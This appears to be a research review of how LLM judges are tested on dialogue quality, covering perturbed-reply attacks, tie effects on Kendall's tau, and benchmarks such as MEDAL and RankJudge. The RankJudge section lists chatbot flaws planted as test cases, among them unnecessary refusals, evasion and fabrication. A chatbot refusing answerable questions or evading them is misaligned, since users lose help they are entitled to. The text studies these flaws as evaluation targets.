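| Dull reply | Interestingness | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.245 |
| Dull reply | Specificity | 0.411 | 0.264 | 0.166 |
| Average | | 0.401 | 0.225 | 0.257 |

ChatGPT had the highest average correlation of the 30 models but a lower ratio than PaLM-2 in six of the eight rows. It detected about a fifth as many contradictions as LLaMA-2-Chat, whose correlation was much lower.

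The researchers damaged whole conversations by applying each change five times to each of 40 good conversations between people and chatbots, which gave 200 cases per change. For self-contradiction, they used 200 examples written by people. The threshold here was 0.1 or 0.2.

| Damage to a conversation | Quality scored | PaLM-2 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order shuffled | Coherence | 0.440 | 0.535 | 0.155 |
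| Utterances replaced | Coherence | 0.490 | 0.730 | 0.075 |
| Generic utterances | Engagingness | 0.295 | 0.145 | 0.620 |
| Self-contradiction | Engagingness | 0.365 | 0.075 | 0.535 |
| Utterances duplicated | Engagingness | 0.230 | 0.095 | 0.665 |
| One speaker repeats the other | Engagingness | 0.285 | 0.090 | 0.445 |
| Content removed | Informativeness | 0.355 | 0.040 | 0.230 |
| Generic utterances | Informativeness | 0.330 | 0.065 | 0.365 |
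| Average | | 0.349 | 0.222 | 0.386 |

ChatGPT was the best of the three judges at detecting when a conversation stopped being coherent, but it rarely marked down one that had become repetitive or empty. LLaMA-2-Chat showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no judge handled every kind of damage well. They didn't run GPT-4 on these tests.

### How far does a score have to fall?

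These ratios probably make the judges look worse than they were, partly because of the threshold. Suppose a program gives every reply a random score between 0 and 1. It would score the original higher than the damaged version by more than θ in $(1-\theta)^2/2$ of cases, which is 32% when θ is 0.2. On the single-reply tests, this program would average 0.31 and rank above ChatGPT. It would also score the damaged version higher by the same margin just as often, but the ratio does not count those cases.

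A judge that hardly varies its scores has the reverse problem. If it gave every sound conversation 0.62 and every shuffled one 0.55, it would rank every pair correctly and still have a ratio of 0. This is probably close to what happened with Chimera-13B. Its coherence scores had a correlation of 0.582, so they evidently carried some information, yet its ratio was 0.000 on both the shuffled conversations and those with replaced utterances. ChatGPT may have had the same problem. In the tests with false replies, most of its scores on one of the two datasets were between 0.8 and 1.0, and within that range no score can drop by more than 0.2.

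The same threshold also means something different for a rating from 1 to 5 than for a probability, so comparisons between ChatGPT and the open models are less reliable than comparisons among the open models.

Ratios are also low because of the qualities the judges were asked to rate. If a witness describes a gunman and then denies seeing one, he contradicts himself, but the denial is still relevant to the question, so a judge that keeps its relevance score high is arguably following instructions. A reply with repeated words can be perfectly understandable, which may be why no judge detected more than 14% of those replies. A judge asked about consistency or naturalness might have caught many more.

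These objections don't apply to every failure. A random reply from another conversation is usually irrelevant, but ChatGPT lowered the relevance score by the required margin in only 39% of cases.

### Twenty bad versions of one reply

Vasselli and colleagues did without a threshold, so a judge passes if it scores the original higher by any amount. They made 20 bad replies for each conversation, by fixed rules that fall into four groups. In the conversation about going for a drink, where the original reply is "I was thinking of getting a soda", the groups work like this:

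| Group | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|
| Speaker tags | A label such as "user:" goes in front, and the reply stays the same |
| Fixed phrases | A stock phrase takes its place, the same one in every conversation |
| Broken grammar | "soda a getting of thinking was I", or only the nouns |
| Repeated context | An earlier remark takes its place, such as the question it should answer |

Two scoring methods can look equivalent by correlation but differ in how often they fail to detect bad replies. The clearest example is GPT-4o's direct and weighted scores on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

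| GPT-4o on DailyDialog | Kendall correlation with people | Attack success rate, average | Attack success rate, speaker tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.562 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Weighted scores | 0.526 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Direct scores have a slightly higher correlation, so a developer who looked only at correlation would choose them and get a judge that fails about three times as often.

The paper's text defines its rate as the share of cases in which the original reply scores higher than the damaged one, but its table only makes sense as the share in which it does not. Otherwise, GPT-4o would have preferred the damaged reply or rated the two equally 90% of the time, despite agreeing fairly well with people about ordinary replies.

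Ties, which count against the judge, probably explain most of the gap. Direct scoring will often give a reply and its labelled copy the same whole number, while weighted scores almost never tie. Suppose the labelled copy outscored the original in 3% of cases under both methods, and tied with it in another 24% under direct scoring. If a tie counted as half a failure, as it does in many pairwise tests, the failure rate for direct scores would be 0.15 instead of 0.27. If ties were excluded, it would be 0.04.

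A tie may not be a mistake here, because a speaker tag does so little harm to a good reply. If the average weights the four groups equally, speaker tags account for about 0.06 of the 0.07 difference between the two methods. On the other three groups, the rates would be about 0.04 for direct scores and 0.03 for weighted ones, so the two methods seem nearly equally robust when replies are plainly bad.

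This test is too lenient with weighted scores because it counts any drop as a success, even one from 4.20 to 4.19, which would not make a reader suspect a problem. Zhang and colleagues' threshold guards against this but penalises judges that use a narrow range of scores. Reporting both the share of pairs in the right order and the typical size of the drop would be fairer than reporting either alone.

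### Does the tie-breaking mean anything?

A weighted score is useful only if it breaks ties in favor of the better answer. Wang and colleagues measured this on RewardBench, where one of two answers to each prompt is known to be better. On a nine-point scale without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. The weighted score picked the better answer in 72% of those ties, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the weighted score picked the better answer in 69% of them.

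Breaking ties also explains nearly all the benefit of weighting. If a tie earns half a point, breaking ties in 17% of pairs with 72% accuracy should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same calculation gives an expected gain of 6.7 points for Llama, which gained 7.1.

When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o gave tied scores slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Models tend to use the same few numbers however many are available.

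The lower correlation of weighted scores on DailyDialog seems odd if they carry more information, but the way Kendall's τ treats ties may explain it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied this in machine translation, where scorers based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave equal scores to between 47% and 70% of the pairs they compared. The paper gives an example with six translations.

| | Scores | Pairs handled wrongly, of 15 | Kendall, adjusted for ties |
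|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| First scorer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Second scorer | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.77 |

The second scorer never puts a worse translation above a better one. Its only fault is that it separates four translations that people rated the same, as a weighted score would. That makes six ties that only people have, and nine pairs in the right order, so Kendall's τ is

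$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{(9+6)\times 9}} = 0.77$$

Whenever people's ratings contain ties, a scorer that never ties cannot reach 1 on this version of the measure. A small deficit such as 0.526 against 0.562 could come from this alone, though it would take the individual scores to confirm it. Deutsch and colleagues also showed that sorting a scorer's decimals into a few coarse buckets can raise its Kendall correlation considerably, although the process only discards information. (Part of the increase comes from groups of translations that all end up tied and drop out of the average.)

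One recommendation is to count the share of pairs that a scorer ranks as people did, including pairs that both rated as ties. If the scorer produces decimals, scores within a margin set before the comparison count as equal. This method would suit dialogue, where people often rate two replies the same.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, ran six small judges on datasets that included Topical-Chat, using five scales from 1–3 to 1–100. In most runs, weighted scores also had a higher Spearman's correlation with people's scores than direct scores did. Each scale was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. The comparison leaves out runs in which a judge gave every item the same score, because the correlation is then undefined. Direct scoring is more likely to produce such runs.

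### One scorer, two kinds of conversation

How often a judge fails a test can depend on the kind of conversation. Vasselli and colleagues found that UniEval failed on 76% of repeated-context items in DailyDialog but only 4% in Topical-Chat.

Differences between the datasets could produce such a gap. In Topical-Chat, each reply is supposed to use a supplied fact, which a repeat of an earlier remark usually doesn't do. A scorer could therefore reject the repeat for ignoring the fact, without detecting the repetition. DailyDialog supplies no such facts, and its replies are about half as long, so a repeated remark is harder to tell from an ordinary short answer.

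A developer who tested UniEval only on Topical-Chat would conclude that it handles repetition well, and would be badly wrong about everyday chat. Khalid and Lee had found less variation with DialogRPT, which failed to mark down unnatural repetition in 86% to 91% of cases across three datasets, so a test on any one of them would have revealed the problem.

### Judges from 2026

There appear to be no published results for current judges on either of these test sets, but other researchers have tried similar damage. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) used MT-Bench, in which an assistant answers a user over several turns and the judge gives a score from 1 to 10. An LLM made the items worse, for example by inserting an unsupported claim, cutting something the user had asked for or replacing a good answer with a needless refusal. Some rewrites instead changed the user's request,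 adding a requirement that the existing answer did not meet. A separate model checked that each change had the intended effect.

| Judge | Damage detected, written by Qwen3.8-Max | Damage detected, written by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% |

Any fall in the score counted as detection, and even by this generous standard the judges missed roughly a third to a half of the damage. These detection rates are much lower than GPT-4o's on DailyDialog, but that does not mean judges have got worse, because removing one requirement from a long, otherwise good answer does far less harm than reversing every word of a short reply. A judge that gives whole-number scores may reasonably leave the answer at 8.

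When Kimi K3 broke a formatting rule that the answer had previously followed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the violations. It did much better on requirements the answer failed to meet, so this failure isn't visible in the overall detection rate of 69%.

The results also depend on which model writes the damage. Across MT-Bench and a set of maths problems, switching between Qwen and Kimi as the writer changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. On the maths problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 48.6% of Qwen's damage and 67.6% of Kimi's, although it judged about 98% of the original answers correctly in both cases. Detection rates are therefore comparable only if the damage is the same.

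Small judges can do even worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, and Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply separately.

| Verdicts on the pair | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% |
| Both replies passed | 21.7% |
| Both replies failed | 22.7% |
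| Both wrong, the wrong way round | 17.8% |

Random guessing would get both replies right in 25% of pairs. Counting replies individually, the judge passed 59% of those that met the criterion and 40% of those that broke it. Its verdicts contained some information, but a single verdict provides very little basis for a decision.

The same model did better when it saw the good and bad versions together. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) had a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B choose between a reference reply and a copy that a program had cut short, shuffled, padded with repeated sentences or damaged in some other way. Leaving out ties, the model chose the reference in 81.5% of its English verdicts, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. Seeing both versions shows the judge exactly what has changed, but a judge of live conversations never has an undamaged version for comparison.

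KC has too little data on repetition to rank the languages. The judge preferred the padded reply in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). In each language, the 40 comparisons all used the same ten replies.

### What a rule can damage

Damaging replies by rule takes little effort and is repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that the replies get worse. For example, keeping only the nouns of "I was thinking of getting a soda" leaves "soda", which is a good answer to a friend who asks what you would like to drink. If a judge scores it as highly as the original, the test wrongly counts that as a failure. One of KC's rules removes capitalised words and others that look like names, and KC applied it unchanged in all four languages. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so to the extent that the rule relies on them, it leaves replies in those languages intact. Another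 rule alters numbers, so it doesn't change the many replies that contain none.

Even real damage may not resemble the failures of modern chatbots, which forget what the user said earlier, answer a slightly different question or agree with something they should have corrected. A judge could pass all 20 of Vasselli and colleagues' attacks without being able to detect any of these failures. Using an LLM to write the damage produces more natural errors but requires a second model to check the first. Hassell and colleagues point out that both models may introduce their own errors and biases.

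Sai and colleagues found that DEB, a scorer from an earlier generation, did well on most replies that a program had altered. But DEB accepted more than half of the human-written decoys in DailyDialog++.

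## Can judges find a flaw inside a long conversation?

The strongest judges of early 2026 could usually find a flaw that researchers had planted in a conversation, at least when told in the prompt that there was one. Weaker judges often failed. In a 2025 test on ordinary chat, none of the judges was good at recognising replies that lacked empathy or common sense.

Some flaws in a reply depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. If a user says at the start that she is vegetarian and eight messages later asks what to cook for friends, a judge that sees only that question and the reply has no reason to mark down a recipe for roast chicken. That judge would also miss the inconsistency if a chatbot called something "the main cause" in one reply and "one of several causes" in a later one. A judge also needs the history to tell whether the chatbot should have asked for clarification. For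 example, "How much was it?" is ambiguous if the conversation has mentioned three prices, but not if it has mentioned only one.

Tests that damage single replies in isolation leave all of this out. Researchers had also damaged whole conversations, but mostly by shuffling, duplicating or replacing lines, which affects several turns at once. One bad reply among good ones is harder to find and closer to the mistakes modern chatbots make.

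### Flaws that chatbots make by themselves

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) collected flaws that chatbots produce without being told to. An LLM played the user, given a scene, a personality, a mood and a language. Another LLM checked whether each user message sounded human and triggered a new one if it didn't. Eight chatbots, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each replied to the same 4,800 opening messages and continued the conversations, for a total of 38,400 dialogues. A filter removed those in which the simulated user switched language or started acting as the chatbot, which left 35,927 in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish.

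GPT-4.1 then checked every dialogue for eight issues, such as repetition or a lack of empathy, and gave each dialogue an overall score from 1 to 5. In every language except German, more than 80% of the dialogues got a 5. A random sample would therefore have contained mostly dialogues with nothing wrong, so the researchers used GPT-4.1's labels to pick 100 dialogues per language, balanced as far as possible across issues, scores and chatbots. People with training in linguistics then labelled these 600 dialogues from scratch. Each language had two annotators, except German and Spanish, which had one each.

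Six LLM judges got the same instructions as the annotators. The researchers measured how well they found each issue by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. Suppose 40 of the 600 dialogues lack empathy, and a judge flags 20 dialogues, 10 of them correctly. Its precision is 50%, its sensitivity is 25% and its F1 is 0.33.

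Even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4 when detecting replies that lacked empathy or common sense. Human annotators did much better when each was scored against the other, so disagreement among people does not explain the whole gap. The judges came close to people on replies that were false, unintelligible or repetitive. The human standard for repetition was fairly low, though, because the annotators agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 to 0.40, depending on the language).

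Mendonça and colleagues also calculated F1 for recognising dialogues without an issue. All six judges matched people on this measure, but a high score is easy to get when issues are rare. The judge in the invented example would get 0.965, and a judge that never flagged anything would get 0.966. Accuracy has the same weakness. The real judges were often right on more than 85% of dialogues while missing most of the issues.

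In one English dialogue, the user plays a book editor who is troubled by the decline of organised religion and asks for recent data on global trends. The chatbot calls it an interesting trend and asks whether she has seen any numbers herself, but never provides any. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the dialogue a 5, on the grounds that the chatbot had dealt well with her questions and feelings. The human annotator gave it 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered her question. Each of the chatbot's replies is friendly and on topic, so the failure is easy to miss unless the judge goes back to what she asked.

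The judges' overall scores correlated only moderately with people's. OpenAI's o3 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.475, and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest, at 0.282. Models that reason before answering mostly did better, especially on empathy and common sense, though GPT-4.1, which does not, nearly matched o3.

### When a judge picks the test

GPT-4.1 had an advantage over the other five judges because it also chose the 600 dialogues. Suppose 1,000 dialogues in the full collection show poor common sense and GPT-4.1 detects 300 of them. The researchers draw their examples mainly from those 300. If GPT-4.1 gave the same verdicts again, its sensitivity would be close to 100% on the sample, although it is only 30% on the full collection. Another judge that detects a different 300 would be just as sensitive but would score far lower on the sample.

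The real effect is weaker than this, because people decided the final labels and GPT-4.1 had fuller instructions the second time. Still, Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains too many of the issues GPT-4.1 could detect. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall sensitivity of the six judges, and there is no way to tell how much of that comes from how the sample was selected.

The bias makes it risky to rank GPT-4.1 against the other judges, but it strengthens the case that judges miss subtle flaws. The sample over-represents flaws that an LLM had already found, and the judges still did badly. They would probably have missed more flaws in dialogues chosen at random.

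The simulated users may have made the task harder than it is in practice. They were LLMs, which are cooperative and seldom complain. A real editor might have written "that's not what I asked", which would give the judge a clue.

### One flaw in one turn

Natural conversations have no labels marking which turn went wrong. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a chatbot plays a guessing game in which a user answers its yes/no questions. The researchers had to use another LLM to label the mistakes in the unscripted games, so those labels are only as accurate as that LLM. Their main tests use games with mistakes inserted on purpose.

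In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to judges. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about a document (a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report). In each pair, one conversation has a single flawed reply and the other should have none. There are seven kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | What the chatbot does in the flawed turn | Pairs written | Pairs kept |
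|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct claim | 132 | 88 |
| Evasion | Sounds thorough but avoids the central point | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer among other details | 174 | 30 |
| Fabrication | Invents an answer that the document does not contain | 180 | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | Ignores a request from early in the conversation | 147 | 79 |
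| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 231 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Says it cannot tell, although the document gives the answer | 171 | 140 |

For each pair of conversations, GPT-5.5 received a document, a flaw and a type of user, such as a sceptical or misinformed one. It planned both conversations turn by turn before writing them. The flawed reply had to match the others in tone and length so that someone skimming would miss the flaw.

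GPT-5.5 wrote the better conversation separately rather than correcting the worse one, so a judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the difference between the two texts. A similar difficulty comes up in both conversations, but in the better one the chatbot handles it well. If the flaw is fabrication, for example, users in both conversations ask something that the document doesn't answer, and the chatbot in the better one admits that the document doesn't say.

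In one pair of conversations about a paper on image generation, the user asks whether some indicator variables are learned in training or "just picked somehow". The paper states that training does not adjust them, and the chatbot in the better conversation says this. In the worse conversation, the chatbot explains what the variables do but says that the material does not show whether training adjusts them.

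GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, using a prompt that included the intended flaw and where it should appear. It first rejected plans that made no sense, such as one where the user asks only precise questions in a conversation about missing clarification. This removed 6 of the 1,200 pairs. It then checked that the finished conversations followed their plans and that the flaw appeared in the right turn and nowhere else, which removed 163. Finally, it split every reply except the flawed one into factual claims and looked for each claim in the document. This removed another 210 pairs that contained unsupported claims, leaving 821.

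After running 21 judges, Tang and colleagues dropped a further 118 pairs on which the judges were all right or all wrong, since those pairs cannot separate good judges from bad ones. They read a sample themselves and removed 17 more. They then discarded the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, another 34, as likely to be mislabeled, which left 652.

A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Random guessing would pick the better conversation half the time, but in a conversation with three turns it would get all three answers right only once in 42 attempts. The rule also denies credit to a judge that picks the right conversation for an irrelevant reason, such as a livelier tone.

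The test is easier than real use in one respect. The prompt defines all seven flaws and states that the worse conversation contains exactly one problematic reply. A judge of live conversations has no such guarantee and must also pass conversations that have no flaws. The pairwise test cannot measure false alarms, because every pair includes a flawed conversation.

### Rating judges and conversations on one scale

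Tang and colleagues treat each verdict as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if its answer is fully right, and the pair wins otherwise. The Bradley-Terry model gives every judge *j* and every pair *q* a strength θ and predicts

$$P(j \text{ is right about } q) = \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + \theta_q}$$

A program finds the strengths that fit all the results best. The researchers then convert them to the Elo scale known from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

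$$R = 400\log_{10}\theta + 1500$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro came top with 1959. The median pair with a missing clarification is rated 1525, so the model predicts that Gemini will be right about such a pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1525-1959)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.082} = 0.92$$

The same calculation gives the predictions in the last two columns below. The median pair with an unnecessary refusal is rated 849.

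| Judge | Rating (95% margin) | Typical missing clarification | Typical unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 (±80) | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 (±65) | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 (±49) | 74% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 (±47) | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 (±43) | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 867 (±42) | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 (±45) | 1% | 38% |

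The best of the 21 judges scored nearly 1,200 points higher than the worst. Almost all of them can recognise a typical refusal, because wording such as "I can't determine that" is easy to spot. A failure to ask for clarification is much harder to detect, since the flawed reply may be a good answer to one reading of the question. Price was a poor guide to quality. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, cost less than a tenth as much per comparison as Gemini 3.1 Pro and outranked several expensive models.

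The judges predate Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, so the ratings do not show how well the best judges of late 2026 would do.

### What weaker judges got wrong

Weak judges tended to overuse the evasion label. About 17% of the pairs contain evasion, but in the worst case a judge's share of evasion verdicts was 41.6 percentage points higher, at nearly 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of verdicts for each flaw type was within 2 points of the true share, which suggests that the definitions are clear enough for a capable judge to tell the types apart.

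Weak judges overuse one label, so they may be finding flaws but misnaming them. To test how much this matters, Tang and colleagues recalculated the ratings without requiring the right flaw type. The gaps between judges narrowed, but the order hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968 between the two rankings. Weak judges must therefore also be worse at finding the right conversation and turn, because otherwise they would have caught up with the leaders.

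Newer models were not always better judges. Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's leading model at the time, but it ranked 11th, well below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, also did better than it in a separate comparison. The researchers studied Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts to correct them. One explained the flaws it most often confused, and another told it to compare two or three possible types of flaw before choosing. The most elaborate told it to answer five diagnostic questions first. None of the prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

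Tang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 lacks a capability that prompting cannot supply, and they advise developers to change the judge instead of the prompt. This may be too strong. Their own explanation is that Opus 4.7 decides how long to think and often thinks too little. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is the cause, a higher setting for thinking effort might help where a new prompt did not, but the main results don't test this because they all use the providers' default settings. Opus 4.7 also did far better on conversations it had written itself.

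### Why the author of the test matters

GPT-5.5 came second on conversations that it had written and checked itself. To test whether this had given it an advantage, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write 150 new pairs from the same kinds of documents. Of these, 131 passed the checks, and the judges disagreed on 107.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs |
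|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.979. Each of the two big moves corresponds to about 200 points on the original scale, which multiplies or divides the odds of a fully correct answer by about three. The new set is small and unaudited, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But both models did better on their own conversations, and chance alone is unlikely to produce two such large moves in the expected directions.

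The researchers call this self-preference. The term usually means that a judge favours text it wrote itself, but that cannot explain these results, because one model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model recognises flaws that match its own interpretation of the definition. Given a definition of evasion, GPT-5.5 writes a reply that fits its interpretation, then applies the same one when it later acts as the judge.

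A model that checks the pairs could also have an advantage as a judge, since the checks keep only flaws it can see. This advantage seems smaller than the writer's. The second set changed only the writer, so GPT-5.5 apparently still did the checking, but it fell to seventh.

Using a single model to write the test conversations can badly misplace two judges while leaving the rest of the ranking intact. Developers should therefore not test a judge on conversations it wrote. If they have to test every candidate judge, they should use at least two models to write the conversations.

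### One conversation at a time

Tang and colleagues also ran a pointwise version of the test on 100 pairs. Each judge saw one conversation at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. The higher-scoring conversation in each pair counted as the judge's choice, and a tie earned half a point.

The pointwise and pairwise rankings of judges on the same pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.809, so a judge that is good at comparing conversations is usually, though not always, good at scoring them.

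The gap between scores is more revealing than the ranking. The instructions reserve a 10 for a flawless conversation and a 4 to 6 for one with a clear but moderate flaw, so a judge that followed them should score the two about five points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap was over four points. The three weakest judges had average gaps of less than one point, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide.

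### Are the planted labels right?

GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked these conversations, so errors it cannot detect will remain. If the supposedly sound conversation contains such an error, a judge that notices it and prefers the other conversation is marked wrong. The instructions for the human audit warn about this. When strong judges miss a pair that weak judges get right, the strong judges' explanations usually point to a second flaw in the conversation that should have none.

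Tang and colleagues audited 120 of the 703 pairs that had divided the judges, and rejected 17 (14%) as wrong or ambiguous. At the same rate, about 83 of the remaining 583 pairs would have the same problem. Even if all 34 of the hardest pairs, which were dropped, were among those 83, about 49 of the final 652 (7.5%) would still have doubtful labels. This is a rough estimate from a small sample. The main text describes the sample as random, but an appendix indicates that the auditors concentrated on suspicious pairs, which would make the estimate too high.

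The audit could also have missed errors, because the researchers did it themselves, could see the intended answer and the judges' verdicts, and only skimmed pairs on which most judges agreed with the label. A stronger check would use people who had to find the flaw without seeing the answer or the verdicts.

Discarding the hardest 5% of pairs can remove some that a test of judges ought to keep. A pair can be hard because its label is wrong, but also because nearly every judge has the same blind spot. In practice, though, many of the discarded labels seem to have been doubtful. Two thirds of the discarded pairs were about missing clarification, as were two thirds of the pairs that the auditors rejected, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a question needs clarifying.

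As further support, the researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of different difficulty. The copy trained on the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest 20%. Wrong labels could explain the gap, but so could correct examples that are too difficult for a small model to learn from.

Removing the hardest pairs barely changes the ranking of judges (the Spearman correlation is at least 0.997), but it does affect how difficult the test appears and which flaws it contains. The earlier checks had a larger effect on the mix of flaws. They rejected most of the disorganised conversations, usually because GPT-5.5 had presented the answer too clearly, and only 30 pairs with that flaw remain. Unnecessary refusals, which are among the easiest flaws to spot, make up more than a fifth of the final set.

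### Judges of working agents

Two studies from June and September 2026 look at agents that handle orders and customer questions, where an error that spans several turns can cost somebody money. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Simulated customers talked to it for five to nine turns, and human reviewers read the transcripts.

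The researchers found that the judge was better at catching faults visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depend on earlier turns. They describe its success in words such as "medium" and "very low", without counts for each type of fault. In one case that depends on earlier turns, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should do so depends on what the cart contains. In another, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order", when the order is three turns back.

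Their headline figures do not measure the judge's ability to find flaws. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate flagged none. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and it ignored the judge's scores. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. Its form allowed scores only for understanding the customer, personalisation and brand voice, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

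Zhang, Wang and Lei take this as evidence that the judge usually detects the problem, but they did not check how many of the notes were correct. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations and together found defects in only 16 (20%). If 20% of the 220 conversations had defects, at most 44 of the 125 notes could be about a conversation with a real defect. The true share may be higher, because each reader missed defects that the other found. Even so, a judge that flags a possible bug in more than half of all conversations is probably raising many false alarms.

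*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) comes from Meta, where LLM judges assess agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Luo and Gao point out that some of the most damaging failures do not show in any single turn, as when an agent asks again for information the customer has already given. They measure judges by net detection rate, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and so takes false alarms into account. A judge that catches 70% of failures and passes 85% of sound conversations scores 0.55, compared with 0 for guessing.

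| | First audit | Final audit | Human reviewers, final audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by the agent | -0.022 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Information missing from the business's data | 0.299 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judges could not distinguish conversations in which the agent had failed from the others, even though Meta had used them for over a year. By the last audit, they were nearly as good as people at identifying the agent's failures and better at identifying missing information. This is the best evidence that judges can be improved to detect faults across whole conversations, but it comes from one company. The judges, the guidelines and the reviewers' training all changed between audits, so we can't tell from the results which change helped.

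Newer judges also agree closely with one another about long conversations. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges made 77,481 decisions about replies in multi-turn dialogues, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.835. They ranked the tested models in nearly the same order and did not significantly favour models from their own family. This does not contradict the results with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which concerned whether judges recognise flaws they wrote themselves. High agreement does not rule out shared errors, since all three judges could miss that a reply ignores the same earlier instruction.

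Only conversations with known answers can reveal that kind of error. Before *SIT-Eval* (2026) uses a judge to assess AI tutors, the judge must show that it can separate correct from incorrect tutoring in a set of dialogues whose outcomes the researchers already know.

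## Do verdicts change with order, length, wording or the author of the reply?

Verdicts often change with features that should not matter, though much less for some judges than for others. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the better of two summaries. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the choice in 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge and 53% for the least steady. The evidence on length and on whether judges favour their own replies is more mixed. The basic test is always to change one feature, keep the rest fixed and count how often the verdict changes.

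### The MT-Bench study

Many of these tests go back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The MT-Bench benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. For example, a user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

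GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties. They therefore also exclude verdicts that depended on order, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its choice after the two replies were swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first answers and people agreed with each other on 63%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 does about as well as a person on either measure, but 66% is a better guide to how often it matches one person's vote.

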